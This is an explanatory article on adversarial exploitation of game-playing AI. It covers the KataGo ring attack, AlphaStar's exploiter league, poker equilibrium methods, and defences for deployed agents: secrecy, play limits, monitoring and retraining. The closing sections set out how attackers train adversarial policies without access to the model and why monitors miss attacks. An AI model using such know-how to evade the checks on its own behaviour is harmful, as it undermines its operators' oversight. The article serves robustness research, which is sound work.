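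In a more recent interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in such positions. People usually understand rings after a few examples, but the network needs examples of nearly every variation.

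### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success, and that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Because Shin had a head start, the result doesn't contradict KataGo's superiority in even games.

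Shin won by playing well, and press accounts of the match mention no ring. He had studied KataGo for months. In the second game, KataGo chose a long opening pattern typical of Go programs, which was good play but a habit Shin had prepared for. He followed the pattern correctly for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate the game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

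Shin also told reporters that KataGo is "too perfect" because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This fits the way its search works, since a trap gets a poor score if KataGo can find a reply that escapes it, even if a tired person would probably miss that reply. KataGo therefore plays as if Shin would make no mistakes, and misses some chances to win against a human.

KataGo's developers released a transformer network in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the network is much stronger at the same speed and misreads fewer complicated fights. No attack on it seems to have been published. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that switching to a transformer won't by itself protect KataGo, but their transformer hadn't practised on ring positions, so the new network may well be harder to beat.

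### Standards short of perfection

Perfect Go would be unexploitable, but nobody can compute it. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards that researchers can test.

- An agent is *human-robust* if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do much better.
- It has high *training-compute robustness* if an adversary that beats it is expensive to train.
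- It has high *inference-compute robustness* if its results against an adversary improve quickly when it gets more time to think.

All the programs in the table fail the first standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the ring or decline to make the gift. The second standard has an upper limit, because a copy of the agent wins half its games against the original, so nobody needs to spend more than the agent's training cost to reach 50 percent. An attacker who has the network file can reach 50 percent without any training.

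### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind tried to make AlphaStar hard to exploit during training. Simple self-play can go round in circles, as when an agent learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, and then forgets how to answer rock. For 44 days in 2019, DeepMind trained a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, one for each of StarCraft's three races, had to beat everyone. They played about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against saved versions of earlier league members.
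- Main exploiters played only to find faults in the main agents. They didn't need to be good in general.
- League exploiters looked for faults that the whole league shared.

When an exploiter won more than 70 percent of its games against its targets, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy for the main agents to practise against. Main exploiters then restarted from the network trained on human games to look for a new weakness. League exploiters restarted from it a quarter of the time.

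The main agents practised most against the opponents that beat them most often. In one version of the rule, an opponent that the agent beats with probability x gets a weight of (1 − x)². Suppose an agent beats three saved opponents 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays about 1 percent of these games against the easiest opponent, 28 percent against the middle one and 71 percent against the hardest. Smaller-scale tests indicated that adding exploiters made the main agents stronger.

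The league restarts its exploiters, an important difference from the nine rounds in Go, where each adversary continued from the last and kept returning to rings. A league can still repair only the faults its exploiters find. AlphaStar's high ranking is weak evidence of security, because it played anonymously online and opponents couldn't practise against a fixed copy.

A related method, PSRO, chooses practice opponents by calculation. In rock-paper-scissors, a program might start with only rock. The best reply is paper, so it adds paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the program adds scissors. With all three, the best mixture is one third each, no reply beats it, and the process stops. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO, or the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, might find attacks like the ring and train programs to resist them, but they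 didn't test either method in Go.

### Strategies with nothing to exploit

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy with zero exploitability. When both players use such strategies, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy. The strategy needs randomness in poker, because an opponent could otherwise work out the cards from the bets, but not in Go or chess.

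A small poker game shows how this works. Two players, Ann and Ben, each put one chip in the pot. Ann gets a winning hand or a losing hand with equal probability, and only she knows which. She may bet two more chips. If she doesn't, they compare hands. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his chip, or call by matching the bet and compare hands. Ann should always bet with a winning hand, so her only real decision is how often to bluff with a losing one. The table gives her average profit per hand.

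| Ann's strategy with a losing hand | Ben always calls | Ben always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | +1 | 0 |
| Bluff half the time | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always bluff | 0 | +1 |

If Ann bluffs with half of her losing hands and Ben always calls, she gains 3 chips with each winning hand, loses 3 with each bluff, and loses 1 with each losing hand she doesn't bluff. Her average gain is 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 chips per hand. Ben can't lower this, even if Ann tells him her strategy.

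But she also earns only 0.5 if Ben calls every time, when she could earn 1 by never bluffing. Equilibrium play gives up this extra profit against weak opponents. If Ann stops bluffing, Ben can start folding, and her profit falls to 0. He might even have called every time to get her to stop bluffing.

In full-sized poker, equilibrium play still profits from outright mistakes, such as calling with a hand that can't win. Libratus beat the professionals this way. It didn't need to know their habits, and they couldn't mislead it by faking habits.

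### How poker programs approach equilibrium

Poker programs such as Libratus use regret minimization, which adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. With two players, the average strategy's exploitability is at most the sum of the players' average regrets. In the basic method, the upper bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

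In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used a faster variant to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Their program's exploitability was less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand, too little to detect reliably in a lifetime of play.

No-limit hold'em is too large for this, so programs solve a simplified version that includes only some bet sizes. If the program treats a bet of $150 as though it were $100, an opponent may profit by betting $150 whenever the difference favours them. In 2016, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several leading no-limit programs for such weaknesses, using a simple adversary that knew their strategies. It won more than three big blinds a hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The programs had done well against each other because none of them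 searched for such weaknesses.

Libratus's opponents looked for weaknesses in its strategy, and its nightly patches relied on this. Each night, it picked out the bets that the professionals made often and that were furthest from the sizes it had already solved. By morning, it had added a near-equilibrium response to some of them.

These patches were safer than KataGo's because the method behind them minimises what any opponent could win. KataGo's extra training games only train it further on positions like those it has already encountered.

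### Where the guarantee ends

Von Neumann's guarantee fails with three players, as another small game shows. Three people each choose heads or tails at the same time. If one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them one chip. Choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy, and it earns an average of 0 when the others also choose independently at random. But if the other two secretly agree to match each other, the random player pays two chips half the time, for an average loss of one chip a round. If the partners also pick their shared choice at random, no strategy avoids this loss.

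The same game has other equilibria. If everyone always picks heads, nobody gains by changing, and the same is true of tails. But a player who always picks heads loses two chips a round to two opponents who always pick tails. Choosing an equilibrium strategy therefore protects a player only if the others choose the same equilibrium and don't cooperate against that player. Methods for minimising exploitability also typically don't scale to games with many agents or very complicated moves, according to Li and colleagues.

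Equilibrium also requires a number for every outcome. The agent that circled for coins could play its points game perfectly and still lose every race. Nobody can assign a number to every conversation that a shop-running or customer-service AI might have, so its exploitability has no exact value. But its owner can usually identify some unacceptable outcomes. In the bargaining game with costs of 30, a rule outside the model that rejects any share below 30 prevents any opponent from making the model lose money. An opponent can still take nearly all the profit. The prompt rules that the researchers tried in that game raised the models' share, but not to an equal split.

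### Protecting an agent in use

A deployed agent may stay the same for months while its opponents study it and improve. Its owner can hide the model, limit how often people can play against it, watch for suspicious games, or keep retraining it.

Hiding the model gives only limited protection. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, trained adversaries without access to the victim's network, training rewards or value estimates. The adversaries learned only whether the victim had succeeded, and they received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. In the blocking game between simulated robots, the best adversary won 83.91 percent of the time. In four single-robot tasks, adversaries that could slightly alter the victim's observations reduced the performance of agents trained to resist such changes by 34 to 54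 percent. In Go, the ring strategy also beat Golaxy and FineArt, whose developers keep their networks private. Secrecy helps mainly because attackers have to practise on the owner's server, where the owner can control access.

There is no good direct evidence on limiting how many games someone can play, but the amount of training required suggests that a limit would stop some attacks. The robot adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained needed 20 million steps, and no ordinary player would need that much access. Limits do much less against someone who has prepared elsewhere. The original ring adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero without ever having trained on it. At that rate, an attacker restricted to 50 games would have a 96 percent chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.939⁵⁰).

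No direct measurements exist of how well monitoring works in these games. An agent's own confidence is a poor alarm, since KataGo's often stayed high until just before it lost its ring. A sudden fall from near-certain victory to defeat is a better signal, but it comes too late to prevent the loss. The opponent's style is also ambiguous, because the ring adversary plays like a beginner on most of the board, so it is hard to distinguish from a real beginner. Suppose one game in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 90 percent of attacks but also flags 1 percent of honest games. Out of 100,000 games it would flag 90 attacks and 999 honest games, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be real. That is good enough for choosing games to review, but not for banning players automatically.

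A narrow check works better when programmers can describe the mistake exactly. The rule against passing too early stopped the pass attack, but *Pass attack* reports that adversaries trained against the protected version then learned a different strategy, the ring attack.

Retraining is the defence with the best evidence behind it. Over the nine rounds in Go, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. An owner who keeps records of lost games can skip that search, because the attacker has already done it. The attacker can then look for another variation, so the owner's losses depend on how many games pass before somebody notices the pattern and the retrained agent is ready. Libratus's developers cut this delay to one night, whereas KataGo still had gaps after more than a year of practice on ring positions.
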